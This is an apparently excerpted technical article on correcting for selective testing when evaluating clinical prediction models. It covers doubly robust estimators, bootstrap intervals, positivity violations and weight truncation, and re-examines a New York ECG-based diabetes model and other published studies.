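To estimate the false positive rate, the analyst replaces each label or probability with one minus its value. Repeating both calculations at every threshold gives a corrected ROC curve.

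The disease model and the clinical model under evaluation both estimate a patient's risk, but the disease model can use everything in the record, including the reasons for testing, while the clinical model may use only an ECG and a few demographics. The evaluation would be circular if the analyst set *r* equal to the clinical model's own prediction. Full imputation would then measure how well the clinical model would perform if its predictions were true, and the clinical model would always appear perfectly calibrated.

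Weighting uses a model of testing and imputation uses a model of disease, so each method is unaffected by errors in the other's model. Imputation is often more precise because it also uses the predicted risks of untested patients. But it is harder to check where testing is rare. Large weights show when a weighted estimate depends on a few patients, whereas a disease model gives every untested patient a plausible probability even if its training data included almost no similar patients.

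### Doubly robust estimates

The fourth of Alonzo and Pepe's methods uses both models. In place of the label, each patient contributes

$$\tilde{Y} = r + \frac{M}{e}\,(Y - r)$$

and the corrected sensitivity is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\sum A\,\tilde{Y}}{\sum \tilde{Y}}$$

Every patient contributes the disease model's estimate, *r*. A tested patient also contributes the estimate's error, *Y* − *r*, multiplied by the patient's weight, which corrects the model for similar untested patients as well.

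Statisticians call this method doubly robust because it needs only the disease model or the weights to be right, not both. If the disease model is right, its errors average zero among similar patients, and they still average zero after being multiplied by wrong weights. If the weights are right, the weighted errors add up to the disease model's total error in the whole population and cancel it.

In the 10,000-patient example, suppose the wrong disease model uses the flag but not the risk factor, and the wrong testing model gives everyone the same 14% chance of being tested. The table lists the estimated sensitivity. The correct value is 76.7%.

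| Method | Both models right | Only the disease model wrong | Only the testing model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 76.7% | 76.7% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Full imputation | 76.7% | 72.9% | 76.7% | 72.9% |
| Mean score imputation | 76.7% | 72.9% | 76.7% | 72.9% |
| Doubly robust | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 72.9% |

Rotnitzky, Faraggi and Schisterman (2006) developed an estimator of this kind for the AUROC in *Doubly robust estimation of the area under the receiver-operating characteristic curve*. It is consistent (it approaches the true AUROC as the sample grows) if either the disease model or the testing model is correct. *Estimation of the ROC curve under verification bias* later studied the method for the whole ROC curve.

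One doubly robust formula for the AUROC, adapted from a 2024 paper described below, starts from the chance that patient *i* is sick and patient *j* is healthy. According to the disease model, this is *q* = *r*ᵢ(1 − *r*ⱼ). Each pair then contributes

$$D_{ij} = q_{ij} + \frac{M_i M_j}{e_i e_j}\,\big[Y_i(1-Y_j) - q_{ij}\big]$$

and the corrected AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} D_{ij}\,C_{ij}}{\sum_{i \neq j} D_{ij}}$$

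As with sensitivity, the formula starts from the disease model's estimate and adds a weighted correction wherever the truth is known.

Alonzo writes that he and Pepe recommended the doubly robust method in practice. It protects against one of its two models being badly built, but both usually draw on the same record. If that record omits a reason for testing that is related to the disease, both models will be wrong and the method offers no protection.

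Doubly robust estimates can also be unreliable in small samples. *Bias-corrected methods for estimating the receiver operating characteristic surface* (To Duc, Chiogna and Adimari, 2015) points out that they can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a healthy tested patient with an estimated risk of 0.3 and a weight of 20 contributes 0.3 − 20 × 0.3, or −5.7 cases of disease. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) warns that when the outcome model is wrong and the weights vary greatly, a doubly robust estimate can be worse than one from the outcome model alone.

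### Evaluating a model in a new population

Statisticians have recently developed similar methods for applying a prediction model from one population to another. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* distinguishes generalisability, where the target population includes the original one as a non-random part, from transportability, where the two populations are separate. Applying a model developed in Manchester hospitals to all UK hospitals is an example of the first, and applying a hospital model to primary care patients is an example of the second. Selective testing resembles generalisability because tested patients are part of the target population. For a separate population, the weight 1/*e* becomes (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is now the chance that a person in the combined data comes from the original population.

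Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, studied measures that average individual scores, such as the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome). Besides weighting, they propose predicting each person's score directly. In the 10,000-patient example, the model correctly classifies 66% of tested patients with the risk factor and 89% of tested patients without it. Applying these rates to all 2,000 patients with the risk factor and all 8,000 without it gives the correct accuracy of 84.4%.

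Morrison and colleagues assume that the clinical model's inputs are available for everyone, but the calculation also works if the analyst predicts scores from *Z* alone. It could therefore be a second way to include the New York outpatients without an ECG, and a doubly robust estimate could combine it with weighting.

Their paper also explains when it is safe to estimate the probabilities with machine learning. Flexible methods such as boosted trees make fewer assumptions but usually need more data to become accurate. A weighted estimate that uses them also becomes accurate more slowly as data is added, so the usual confidence intervals may not be valid even in large samples. In a doubly robust estimate, the remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors. If both errors are about 0.1 with 10,000 patients, their product is about 0.01, comparable to ordinary sampling error.

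This is a possible weakness of the New York study, which combined boosted trees with weighting alone. A doubly robust version was available for outpatients who already had an ECG. The study did check that the estimated probabilities were well calibrated, which gives some reassurance about the estimate but less about its interval.

Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) developed three estimators for the AUROC in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*. They applied the estimators to a lung cancer model built from a screening trial, using a national health survey to represent the target population. The survey included people's characteristics but not their outcomes, just as a hospital's records do for untested patients.

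*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) extended these methods to data from several studies. This makes positivity easier to satisfy, because each kind of person in the target population needs a chance of appearing in at least one study, not every study. The doubly robust AUROC formula above is a version of the paper's formula for tested patients who belong to the target population.

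Weighting can also help in choosing a threshold for the target population. One common rule picks the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In the version of the 10,000-patient example with four predicted risks, applying this rule to the unweighted data means flagging only patients with a risk of 36%. Sensitivity at that threshold appears to be 86%, but in the whole population it finds only 60% of cases. Applying the rule to the weighted data means flagging patients with a risk of 11% or more, which finds 77%. Selective testing can therefore lead a hospital to choose a poor threshold for a good model, as well as to misjudge the model's performance.

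### How uncertain a weighted estimate is

A weighted estimate has two sources of random error: which patients doctors happened to test, and the estimation of the probabilities. The bootstrap can account for both by imitating repeated samples:

1. Draw patients at random from the whole dataset, tested and untested, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. If patients have several visits, keep each patient's visits together.
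2. Fit the measurement-probability model again in the new sample and calculate new weights.
3. Calculate the weighted performance measure.
4. Repeat the first three steps, perhaps 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

An analyst who skips the second step treats the estimated probabilities as known, which can make the interval too wide or too narrow. In the example where doctors happened to test 440 patients instead of 400, refitting would reduce the weight from 20 to 18.2, so the group would again represent 8,000 people. Refitting offsets part of the chance variation in this way, and an interval computed without it can be too wide. With a complicated model and few tested patients, the fitted probabilities may vary a good deal between samples, and an interval that ignores this variation may be too narrow.

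Jethani and colleagues used 100 bootstrap rounds for each measure and do not mention refitting the measurement-probability model. The limits of a 95% interval are rather rough with 100 rounds because they depend on the two or three most extreme results at each end. The smallest possible p-value with 100 rounds is 1/101.

In the 10,000-patient example, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 65% to 89% for the weighted sensitivity. The unweighted interval is about 84% to 93%. The weighted interval is almost three times as wide, but only the weighted interval contains the true value of 76.7%. About 94% of the weighted estimate's variance comes from the ten tested patients who have the disease but not the risk factor, so testing more patients with the risk factor would barely narrow the interval.

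Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, examined how much the corrected estimate depends on such patients. They simulated a screening study in which few people with a negative test had their disease status verified. As the number of verified false negatives varied between 0 and 4, the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. In some simulations, the middle 95% of results covered as much as 60% of the possible range, so a correction that is right on average can still be of little use in a single study.

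*Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) notes that reweighting is also imprecise when the labelled sample is small, as it often is in hospital records, and can perform poorly when the model used for the weights is badly estimated.

Multiple imputation is another way to obtain an interval when every patient has a predicted risk. The analyst fills in each missing label at random according to the disease model, repeats this to create *m* complete datasets, and calculates the AUROC in each. The final estimate is the average, and its variance is

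$$V = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

where *W* is the average variance within a dataset and *B* is the variance of the estimates between datasets. Filling in each label only once would leave out *B* and treat guesses as observations.

Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018), in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, compared intervals of this kind in simulated samples of 50, 100 and 200 people. Imputing labels with logistic regression gave the most reliable intervals and made the choice of variance formula matter less. When less than about 70% of the data were missing, they preferred another method, filling each gap with a value from a similar patient. All this was simulated with labels missing at random given the record, so the results do not show how the intervals perform when that assumption fails.

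Researchers have disputed whether multiple imputation is better than Begg and Greenes's correction. According to Alonzo, Harel and Zhou claimed in 2006 that it was, but de Groot and colleagues later found computational errors in their work. A new comparison found that the two methods gave similar results when the reasons for verification were straightforward, and recommended multiple imputation when the reasons were complicated or unknown.

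Researchers often add cross-fitting to doubly robust estimates that use machine learning. They divide the patients into parts and calculate each part's contribution with models fitted to the other parts, so that no patient influences his or her own estimated probability. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses cross-fitting to estimate ROC curves in a new population. It bases the confidence interval for the AUROC on a separate estimator of the area, which avoids approximating the uncertainty of the entire curve.

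### Weights in training and in evaluation

Jethani and colleagues used the weights three times: to train the neural network, to choose its settings, and to evaluate it. In training, the program looks for the model that minimizes

$$\sum w\,L\big(f(X), Y\big)$$

where *L* is a penalty for inaccurate predictions. Weighting here changes the model itself, because mistakes on patients with large weights cost more. Weighting in evaluation leaves the model alone and changes only the estimate of how well it performs. An analyst can therefore use weights to evaluate a model that someone else trained without them.

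Weighting matters less in training when whether a patient is tested depends only on the model's inputs, because a flexible model with enough data would then learn the right risks with or without weights. A simple model can still benefit, because it cannot fit every kind of patient well and the weights determine which kinds it fits best.

When the model's inputs don't include the reasons for testing, unweighted training produces wrong risk estimates. In the 10,000-patient example, if the model does not use the risk factor, unweighted training would give flagged patients a risk of 34.0%, the figure among tested patients. Training with weights of 2 and 20 would give them the correct 24.5%.

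Large weights can also make training unstable, since the model may fit itself to a few unusual patients. A developer might reasonably use milder weights, or none, and accept some bias for a more stable model. Evaluating the model on separate patients with the full weights can show whether this trade-off helped. Milder weights in the evaluation would change the population to which the result applies.

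Evaluating a model with the same wrong weights used to train it can hide the error. In this example, if training and evaluation both used equal weights, the model would appear perfectly calibrated even though it overestimates flagged patients' risk by more than a third.

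## What weighting has changed in published studies

In the New York study, Jethani and colleagues evaluated their network on 34,106 HbA1c-tested visits by patients with no known diabetes, and weighted the results to represent outpatients generally. HbA1c was in the diabetic range at 1,682 of these visits (4.9%).

### The New York results

The researchers compared the ECG model with three tools that do not use an ECG. One was another neural network, trained on patients from the same health system, that used only information a clinic could easily ask for. The others were the American Diabetes Association (ADA) risk test and QDiabetes-2018, a risk calculator developed for the United Kingdom. At the ADA's recommended cut-off of 5 points, its test caught about 70% of diabetes cases. The researchers set the other tools' thresholds to catch the same share, which makes the PPVs comparable. All figures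 in the table are weighted, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Tool | AUROC | PPV at about 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| ECG model | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) | 13% (12–14%) |
| Questionnaire network | 0.76 (0.75–0.77) | 11% (10–11%) |
| ADA risk test | 0.69 (0.69–0.70) | 9% (8–9%) |
| QDiabetes-2018 | 0.69 (0.68–0.70) | 8% (8–9%) |

At these rates, a clinic would do about eight HbA1c tests per case found with the ECG model and about eleven with the ADA test. The questionnaire network accounts for 0.07 of the 0.11 difference in AUROC between the ADA test and the ECG model, which means much of the improvement did not come from the ECG.

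The ranking of the four tools may be more reliable than their individual figures, because an error in the weights could move all the figures in the same direction. But such an error could also change the ranking, as selective testing did for two models in the 10,000-patient example.

Two further comparisons provide less evidence about untested patients. Two heart-rhythm specialists tried to judge which patients had diabetes from 100 ECGs, all from tested patients. They reached AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.61, against 0.82 for a network that used only the ECG. The researchers also followed patients who did not have diabetes at the visit. Within a year, diabetes developed in 12% of those the ECG model had flagged and 4% of the others. However, diabetes could enter the record during that year only if someone tested or diagnosed the patient again, so selective testing may have affected this result too.

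### From a PPV to 5,380 undiagnosed cases

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the hospital had run the model on every outpatient who already had an ECG. Of the 112,580 such patients without known diabetes, 95,629 had no HbA1c test. (A table in the same preprint puts the number at 94,245.) The model flagged 36,355 of the untested patients. Its weighted PPV in the population with an ECG was 14.8%, against 8.5% for the ADA test, which gives

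$$36{,}355 \times 0.148 \approx 5{,}380$$

additional diagnoses.

The first number is a simple count, because the model needs only an ECG and basic patient details. The second is an estimate about people who had no HbA1c test. Its 95% interval is 13.7% to 15.7%, or 4,980 to 5,710 cases, but that range covers only random error. The estimate also depends on tested patients being representative of untested patients with similar records, and on the capped weights being close to correct.

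Multiplying the two numbers involves another approximation, because the PPV of 14.8% describes all flagged patients with an ECG, while the 36,355 are only those without an HbA1c test. About 17% of flagged patients had the test. If 20% of them had diabetes, the PPV among the untested would be 13.7%, and the projection would drop to about 5,000.

The projection calls for more caution because it seems high compared with the results for tested patients. The 5,380 projected cases are 5.6% of the untested patients, while 4.9% of tested visits revealed diabetes. If the model caught only 70% of cases in the untested group as well, about 8% of those patients would have undiagnosed diabetes. I would expect a lower rate in untested patients, because doctors tend to order an HbA1c test when they suspect the disease. The preprint cites a national estimate of 8.5 million undiagnosed adults, a little over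 3% of American adults, although patients with an ECG are older than average.

The study's data contain one reason untested patients might have more undiagnosed diabetes than expected. Testing found diabetes in 3.5% of tested visits by patients with high blood lipids on record and 6.0% of the others. Patients with high lipids may see doctors more often, which would make their diabetes more likely to have been diagnosed already, and the evaluation excluded everyone with known diabetes. High lipids were on record for 42% of tested visits but only 34% of all patients with an ECG. Correcting for this difference alone would raise the estimated prevalence only from 4.9% to 5.1%. Other variables would have to add much more for it to reach 8%. Testing a random sample of the flagged patients would show whether the projection is about right.

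### How much the New York correction mattered

It is hard to tell how much weighting changed these results. The preprint's text gives weighted AUROCs and PPVs, while unweighted performance appears only in a figure, which plots PPV and F1 but not AUROC. The researchers report, however, that dropping the weights changed the ECG model's performance by much less than would be needed to cancel its advantage.

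The ADA test's figures allow a rough estimate of one correction. Its sensitivity was 70.5%, its specificity 58.7% and its PPV 9%. If all three are weighted, they imply

$$\text{odds of diabetes} = \frac{0.09}{0.91} \times \frac{1-0.587}{0.705} \approx 0.058$$

or a prevalence of about 5.5%. Rounding in the PPV means that it could be anywhere from 5.2% to 5.8%. Weighting therefore seems to have raised the estimated prevalence slightly, from 4.9%.

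Among patients with an ECG, doctors had ordered an HbA1c test for about 17% of those the model flagged and 14% of those it did not. This weak relationship between testing and the model's output is one reason to expect a modest correction. But the correction to PPV also depends on whether doctors tended to test the flagged patients who really had diabetes, and we cannot tell that from these percentages.

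Jethani and colleagues published a later version in 2026, with Hao Zhang as first author, in the proceedings of the Machine Learning for Health symposium. Its abstract describes the same weighting approach and gives no performance figures.

### Studies that report both values

*To weight or not to weight?* (Salvatore, Kundu and colleagues, 2024) compared weighted and unweighted results in three biobanks, which are research collections that link volunteers' blood or tissue samples to their health records. The weights correct for who joined the biobank, not for which tests doctors ordered, but the study is useful because the researchers could check one result against outside figures.

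For the two American biobanks, the study estimated each person's chance of joining by comparing participants with a national health survey. For UK Biobank, it used existing weights based on census data. The table lists the median change in prevalence across about 2,000 diagnoses and the odds ratio for colorectal cancer in women compared with men. American and British cancer statistics suggest that this odds ratio should be between 0.66 and 0.76.

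| Biobank | How people joined | Median change in prevalence | Odds ratio, unweighted | Odds ratio, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Us | Open invitation and clinics, favouring underrepresented groups | −18% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Michigan Genomics Initiative | Mainly before procedures needing anaesthesia | −39% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| UK Biobank | Invitations by post | +6% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Weighting changed the Michigan prevalences most, which makes sense for a biobank that recruited people about to have a procedure. Nearly half of its participants had a cancer diagnosis, and the weights adjusted for cancer. Weighting raised UK Biobank's prevalences because its volunteers were healthier than everyone invited as a whole.

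The results for odds ratios are less encouraging. Weighting moved the Michigan estimate towards the outside figures, barely changed the UK estimate, which already agreed with them, and moved the All of Us estimate slightly further away. On the log scale, the weighted intervals in the American biobanks were more than twice as wide as the unweighted ones. Simpler weights, based on population summary figures, gave odds ratios of 0.71 in Michigan and 0.92 in All of Us, so the All of Us estimate stayed outside the expected range with either method.

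Weighting hardly changed another analysis in the same study. Salvatore and colleagues counted how many underlying patterns were needed to describe 95% of the variation in people's diagnoses, and weighting changed the count from 732 to 711 in All of Us and from 553 to 569 in UK Biobank. Weighting had a larger effect when they searched for diagnoses associated with colorectal cancer. The strongest associations remained, but the number of statistically significant associations fell from 25 to 5 in All of Us and rose from 9 to 26 in Michigan.

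Weights that correct for who joins a biobank can vary widely. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* reports weights from 0.07 to 25.3 for a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles, so one participant could count about 360 times as much as another. Weighting greatly reduced the recorded differences between people who enrolled and the health system's other patients, as good weights should, but this doesn't show whether it reduced unrecorded differences.

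In the Aachen swallowing study, the selection was closer to test ordering because examiners chose which foods each patient tried. Doctors often summarize the examination by its worst result, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 8. A patient who tries four foods has more chances of a bad result than one who tries two, even if both swallow equally well. In the 2013–2018 data, Werner and colleagues found a mean worst score of 6.28 among patients who tried all four foods, 24.1% above the weighted estimate of 5.06 for all patients. In the 2021–2025 data, the difference was 9.8%.

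Averaging each patient's results instead of taking the worst one nearly removed the difference. In the earlier data, patients who tried all four foods had a mean safety score of 67.2 out of 100, compared with a weighted estimate of 68.4. Weighting also changed the average score's AUROCs for predicting pneumonia and other outcomes by less than 0.01.

A weighted estimate can still be wrong, however. In the later data, the unweighted mean of the safety score was 72.6, between the two weighted averages given earlier (65.7 and 74.1). The analysis therefore cannot show whether the unweighted mean is too high or too low.

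In one study of test ordering, researchers could compare the weighted results with a known answer. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* covers patients who were all tested for respiratory viruses, only some of whom also had blood tests for heart damage, heart strain or clotting. Because everyone's virus result was known, the researchers could compare the share of positive virus results among patients who had a given blood test with the share in the whole group.

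Weighting moved several of these estimates towards the whole-group value but greatly reduced precision. For three of the blood tests, the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision) was only 30% to 37% of the number measured. The comparison supports using the weights to correct for differences in viral infection. It is less certain that they would also correct the blood test results themselves, because doctors may order a clotting test for reasons unrelated to the virus.

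Some recent prediction studies use weights to correct for other kinds of selection. *Comparing random forest and elastic net models to predict substance use disorder* checks its main results by recalculating its models' AUROCs with weights that account for who owned a Fitbit. The weights are based on demographics and social circumstances such as income and internet access, so they cannot correct for health differences between owners and non-owners that those variables do not explain.

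*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) concerns recovery after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. One training method it describes applies weights to the patients with known outcomes, but the paper argues that the other outcomes are not missing at random, because patients with unknown outcomes differ fundamentally from the rest. Weighting could correct for recorded differences, but not for unrecorded ones related to the chance of recovery.

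### Weighting chest X-rays by clinical context

*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) used similar mathematics to answer a different question, namely how far a model's performance depends on information that doctors already had before the X-ray. A model might do well partly by picking up signs of a patient's known history instead of signs of the disease itself.

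Researchers trained networks to detect 13 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and tested them on 20,770 images. All the patients had been in hospital before, and the researchers used the discharge summaries from those stays to estimate each patient's probability of having each finding, without using the images. These text-only predictions had AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.77.

They then weighted each image by

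$$w = \frac{P(Y=y)}{P(Y=y \mid C)}$$

where *C* is the probability estimated from the earlier notes. Suppose 10% of images show a finding. An image that shows it in a patient with an estimated probability of 2% counts as 5 (0.10/0.02). If the estimated probability was 40%, the image counts as 0.25. Surprising cases therefore count more, and in the weighted sample a patient's history no longer helps to predict the finding.

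The AUROC fell for all 13 findings, significantly for six. In a stricter comparison, the researchers paired each image that showed a finding with one that did not, from a patient with nearly the same estimated probability. The AUROC then fell significantly for all 13, including from 0.879 to 0.722 for a collapsed lung and from 0.92 to 0.85 for fluid around the lungs.

These falls could mean that the networks relied on signs of patients' history, or that the comparison images were harder to read. The pairing selects patients with a high estimated probability but no finding, who may have other abnormalities that look similar. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot separate these explanations.

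The X-ray weights use the probability of the finding, and describe a hypothetical population in which medical history does not help predict it. A correction for test ordering would instead use the probability that a patient was tested, and would aim to describe a real population that includes untested patients. Every patient in the study had an X-ray, and the weights do not represent patients who did not have one. The lower AUROCs are therefore not estimates of how the models would perform in a hospital, and they do not show that selective ordering had inflated the original figures.

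### When weighting changes a result

For a measure that averages individual scores, such as accuracy, the change has a simple form:

$$\text{weighted} - \text{unweighted} = \text{corr}(w,s) \times \frac{\text{SD}(w)}{\text{mean}(w)} \times \text{SD}(s)$$

The three factors, all calculated from tested patients only, are the correlation between a patient's weight and score, how unequal the weights are, and how much the scores vary. In the 10,000-patient example, they are 0.23, 1.14 and 0.45, which multiply to give the 11.8-point rise in accuracy from 72.6% to 84.4%.

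The formula shows why weighting often changes prevalence more than AUROC. In a biobank that recruits surgical patients, people with many diagnoses get small weights, so the weights are strongly correlated with disease. AUROC does not depend on prevalence. It changes only if weighting changes the mix of patients among the sick or the healthy, and the model ranks some kinds of patients better than others. A stable AUROC is therefore not evidence that PPV, which depends on prevalence, is stable too.

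A small change after weighting can mean that there was little bias to correct. It can also mean that the weights left out the reason doctors ordered the test. Such weights may be nearly equal or unrelated to the scores, in which case the result will not change. In the simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weighting the training data based on the ECG alone changed nothing. In their real data, the choice of label made a large difference. Models trained to detect types of heart attack visible on an ECG had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 for cardiac events among untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, had an AUROC of 0.310.

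Poorly estimated weights can also hide a real effect. In the chest X-ray study, the six findings with significant falls were those whose text-based probabilities were comparatively well calibrated. The smaller changes for the other seven might reflect worse weights rather than models that depended less on patients' history.

Errors can also cancel within a single measure. In the 10,000-patient example, weighting lowers sensitivity but raises specificity, so their average, balanced accuracy, rises only from 79.0% to 80.8%. The model misses almost twice the share of cases that the unweighted estimate suggested, but a reader who saw only balanced accuracy would conclude that selective testing had hardly mattered.

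## Patients who are almost never tested

Weighting relies on positivity, the condition that every kind of patient in the target population has some chance of being tested. A slightly stricter version of the condition is

$$P(M=1 \mid Z=z) \ge \varepsilon > 0 \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the target population}$$

The small constant *ε* keeps the probabilities of testing away from zero, because a one-in-a-million chance of being tested would be no more useful than no chance.

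### Never tested, or missing by chance

*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of positivity violation. In a deterministic (or structural) violation, current practice rules out testing for some group altogether, such as patients whose clean PET scan shows no site to biopsy. Guidelines can have the same effect. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* notes that patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally ineligible for clot-dissolving drugs. A larger sample cannot help in such cases because there are no similar patients left to reweight, a point that *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* makes about clinical trials.

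In a stochastic (or random) violation, doctors sometimes test such patients, but the sample happens to include none of those tested. More data would eventually include some.

Patients who are never tested can look identical in the data to patients who are rarely tested. Zivich and colleagues give a similar example about treatment, in which all 15 people with a certain pair of characteristics received it, so the data don't show what happens to such people without it. Such people may always receive the treatment, or 1% of them may not. Zivich and colleagues call the second case unlucky, but with a 1% chance, a sample of 15 would contain no untreated person 86% of the time. Only someone who knows how doctors make the decision can tell the two cases apart.

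A flexible model does not solve the problem either. In the same example, a random forest (a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees) gave sensible probabilities when each final group in a tree had to contain at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it could estimate a probability of exactly zero, and calculating the weight would then mean dividing by zero.

### What rare testing does to precision

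If a group has *N*<sub>g</sub> of the *N* patients in the target population and doctors test its members with probability *e*, the group adds roughly

$$\frac{N_g\,\sigma^2}{N^2\,e}$$

to the variance of a weighted average, where σ² is the variance of the scores within the group. Halving the chance of testing doubles the group's contribution.

The effective sample size, in equally weighted patients, summarizes the total loss of precision:

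$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

For the 10,000-patient example, the formula gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(1{,}000 \times 2 + 400 \times 20)^2}{1{,}000 \times 2^2 + 400 \times 20^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{164{,}000} \approx 610$$

The effective sample size differs for each measure. For sensitivity, which uses only the 210 tested patients with the disease, it is 75. Even 75 is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the model's results vary equally at every weight. The model catches 90% of cases with the risk factor but only half of those without it, so its results vary most among the patients with the largest weights. The earlier interval for sensitivity, 65% to 89%, is about as wide as 47 equally weighted patients would give.

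If doctors test 0.5% of the patients without the risk factor instead of 5%, they order only 360 fewer tests, but the weights in that group rise from 20 to 200 and the effective sample size falls from 610 to 62. On average, the 40 tested patients in the group include one person with the disease. With exactly one such person, the weighted sensitivity is about 93% if the model flags them and 60% if it does not.

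More than a third of the time, the data would include no such person. The weighted sensitivity would then be about 90%, with a 95% interval of about 86% to 94%, although the true value is 76.7%. Bootstrapping would not reveal the error, because resampling cannot produce a kind of patient that the data lack.

### Truncation

The usual response to extreme weights is truncation, which limits the estimated probabilities to a chosen range. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* writes the limited probability as

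$$\max\big[\varepsilon,\ \min(e,\ 1-\varepsilon)\big]$$

When *ε* is 0.05, an estimate of 1% becomes 5%, and the patient's weight drops from 100 to 20. The upper limit hardly matters in an evaluation, because lowering an estimate from 99% to 95% only raises the weight from 1.01 to 1.05.

The table applies several limits to the 10,000-patient example.

| Largest weight allowed | Patients without the risk factor represented | Effective sample size | Sensitivity | PPV |
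|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no truncation) | 8,000 | 610 | 76.7% | 24.5% |
| 10 | 4,000 | 818 | 82.0% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1,143 | 85.6% | 31.6% |
| 2 | 800 | 1,400 | 88.1% | 34.0% |

Lower limits on the weights make the estimate more precise but move it further from the true value. At a limit of 2, every weight is equal, so the estimate is the same as the uncorrected one.

Whether truncation is worthwhile depends on the sample size. Taking bias and chance together, the estimated sensitivity would typically be off by about 6 percentage points without truncation and 7 with a limit of 10, so truncation would make the estimate slightly less accurate. With a quarter as many patients, the typical error would be about 12 points without truncation and 10 with it, so truncation would help. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, a simulation study on comparing treatments across trials,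 also predicts smaller gains from truncation in larger samples.

That study capped weights at their 95th percentile, a choice it describes as somewhat arbitrary. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* describes the practice of reducing the largest 1% of weights to the 99th percentile. Neither rule would change any weights in the 10,000-patient example, because 29% of the tested patients share the largest weight.

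Truncation also changes the population that the estimate describes. A patient whose probability *e* is below the floor *α* counts as only *e*/*α* of a person, as the table of methods in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows. In the second row above, the floor is 10% and patients without the risk factor have a 5% chance of testing, so each counts as half a person. The sensitivity of 82.0% is therefore correct for a population with 2,000 patients who have the risk factor and 4,000 who do not, but a hospital would be wrong to report it as the sensitivity for all 10,000. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* says that truncation preserves the original target population, unlike trimming, which removes patients with extreme probabilities from the analysis, but this is true only of the population the analyst intends to describe.

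### The floor in the New York study

Jethani and colleagues truncated their estimated probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.98, which capped the weights at 50. They do not calculate how strong this limit is, but their preprint gives enough information to do so.

Clinicians obtained both tests at 1.0% of visits. If the measurement-probability model is calibrated, its estimates average 0.01 over all visits. Each tested visit then has to represent 100 visits on average:

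$$E\left[\frac{1}{e} \,\middle|\, M=1\right] = \frac{1}{P(M=1)} = \frac{1}{0.01} = 100$$

The largest weight allowed was 50, half the average weight needed. Even if all 24,899 tested visits in the random sample had this weight, they would represent only 1.24 million of the 2.48 million visits.

The average also implies that at least half of all visits were below the floor. If more than half had a testing probability of 0.02 or higher, those visits alone would push the average above 0.01. The share below the floor was probably well over half, since it could be exactly half only if every visit below the floor had no chance of testing.

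Normalizing the weights corrects their total but not the mix of patients. With a limit of 50, a visit with a 1.9% chance of testing gets the same weight as one with a 0.1% chance, although they need weights of 53 and 1,000. Doctors obtained both tests at 5.0% of visits with chest pain and 0.96% of the others. If chest pain were their only reason for testing, the correct weights would be about 20 and 104. These weights would reduce the share of visits with chest pain from 5.1% among tested visits to the true 1.0%, but with the limit of 50, the share would fall only to 2.1%.

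However, Jethani and colleagues report that lowering the floor to 0.005 did not significantly affect the estimated performance. At that floor, the largest possible weight was 200, and truncation affected fewer than 10% of the probabilities. The lack of a significant effect is fairly good evidence that the original floor did little harm, because the change could have quadrupled some patients' weights. In the chest pain illustration, a floor of 0.005 would remove the error.

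Visits with a testing probability below 0.005 remain a concern. If they make up less than 10% of all visits and the model is 20 percentage points less accurate on them, they can change overall accuracy by at most about 2 points. But the preprint does not specify whether the 10% refers to all visits or only to tested ones, and rarely tested patients make up a smaller share of tested visits than of all visits. If 10% of tested visits needed an average weight of 400, they would represent 40% of all outpatient visits.

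The floor probably matters much less for the projected 5,380 diagnoses, because the average weight needed among outpatients who already had an ECG was only about 7.

### What the other remedies estimate

*Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) describes the remedies it reviews as replacing the original question with a somewhat different one that the data can answer. For each common choice, the table lists the question it answers and the sensitivity it would give in the 10,000-patient example.

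| Method | Question it answers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Full or stabilised weights | How well does the model do on all patients? | 76.7% |
| Restricting the population to patients with the risk factor | How well does it do on patients whom doctors often test? | 90.0% |
| Overlap weights | How well does it do on patients whom doctors might or might not test? | 86.5% |
| Disease model | How well does it do on all patients, if the disease model is right about the untested ones? | 76.7% if it is right |

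Excluding patients who are almost never tested from the evaluation is the most transparent option, provided the hospital also stops using the model on them. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) objects that this approach gives no guidance about the excluded patients. Applying the result to them anyway assumes that they are like the patients who were included.

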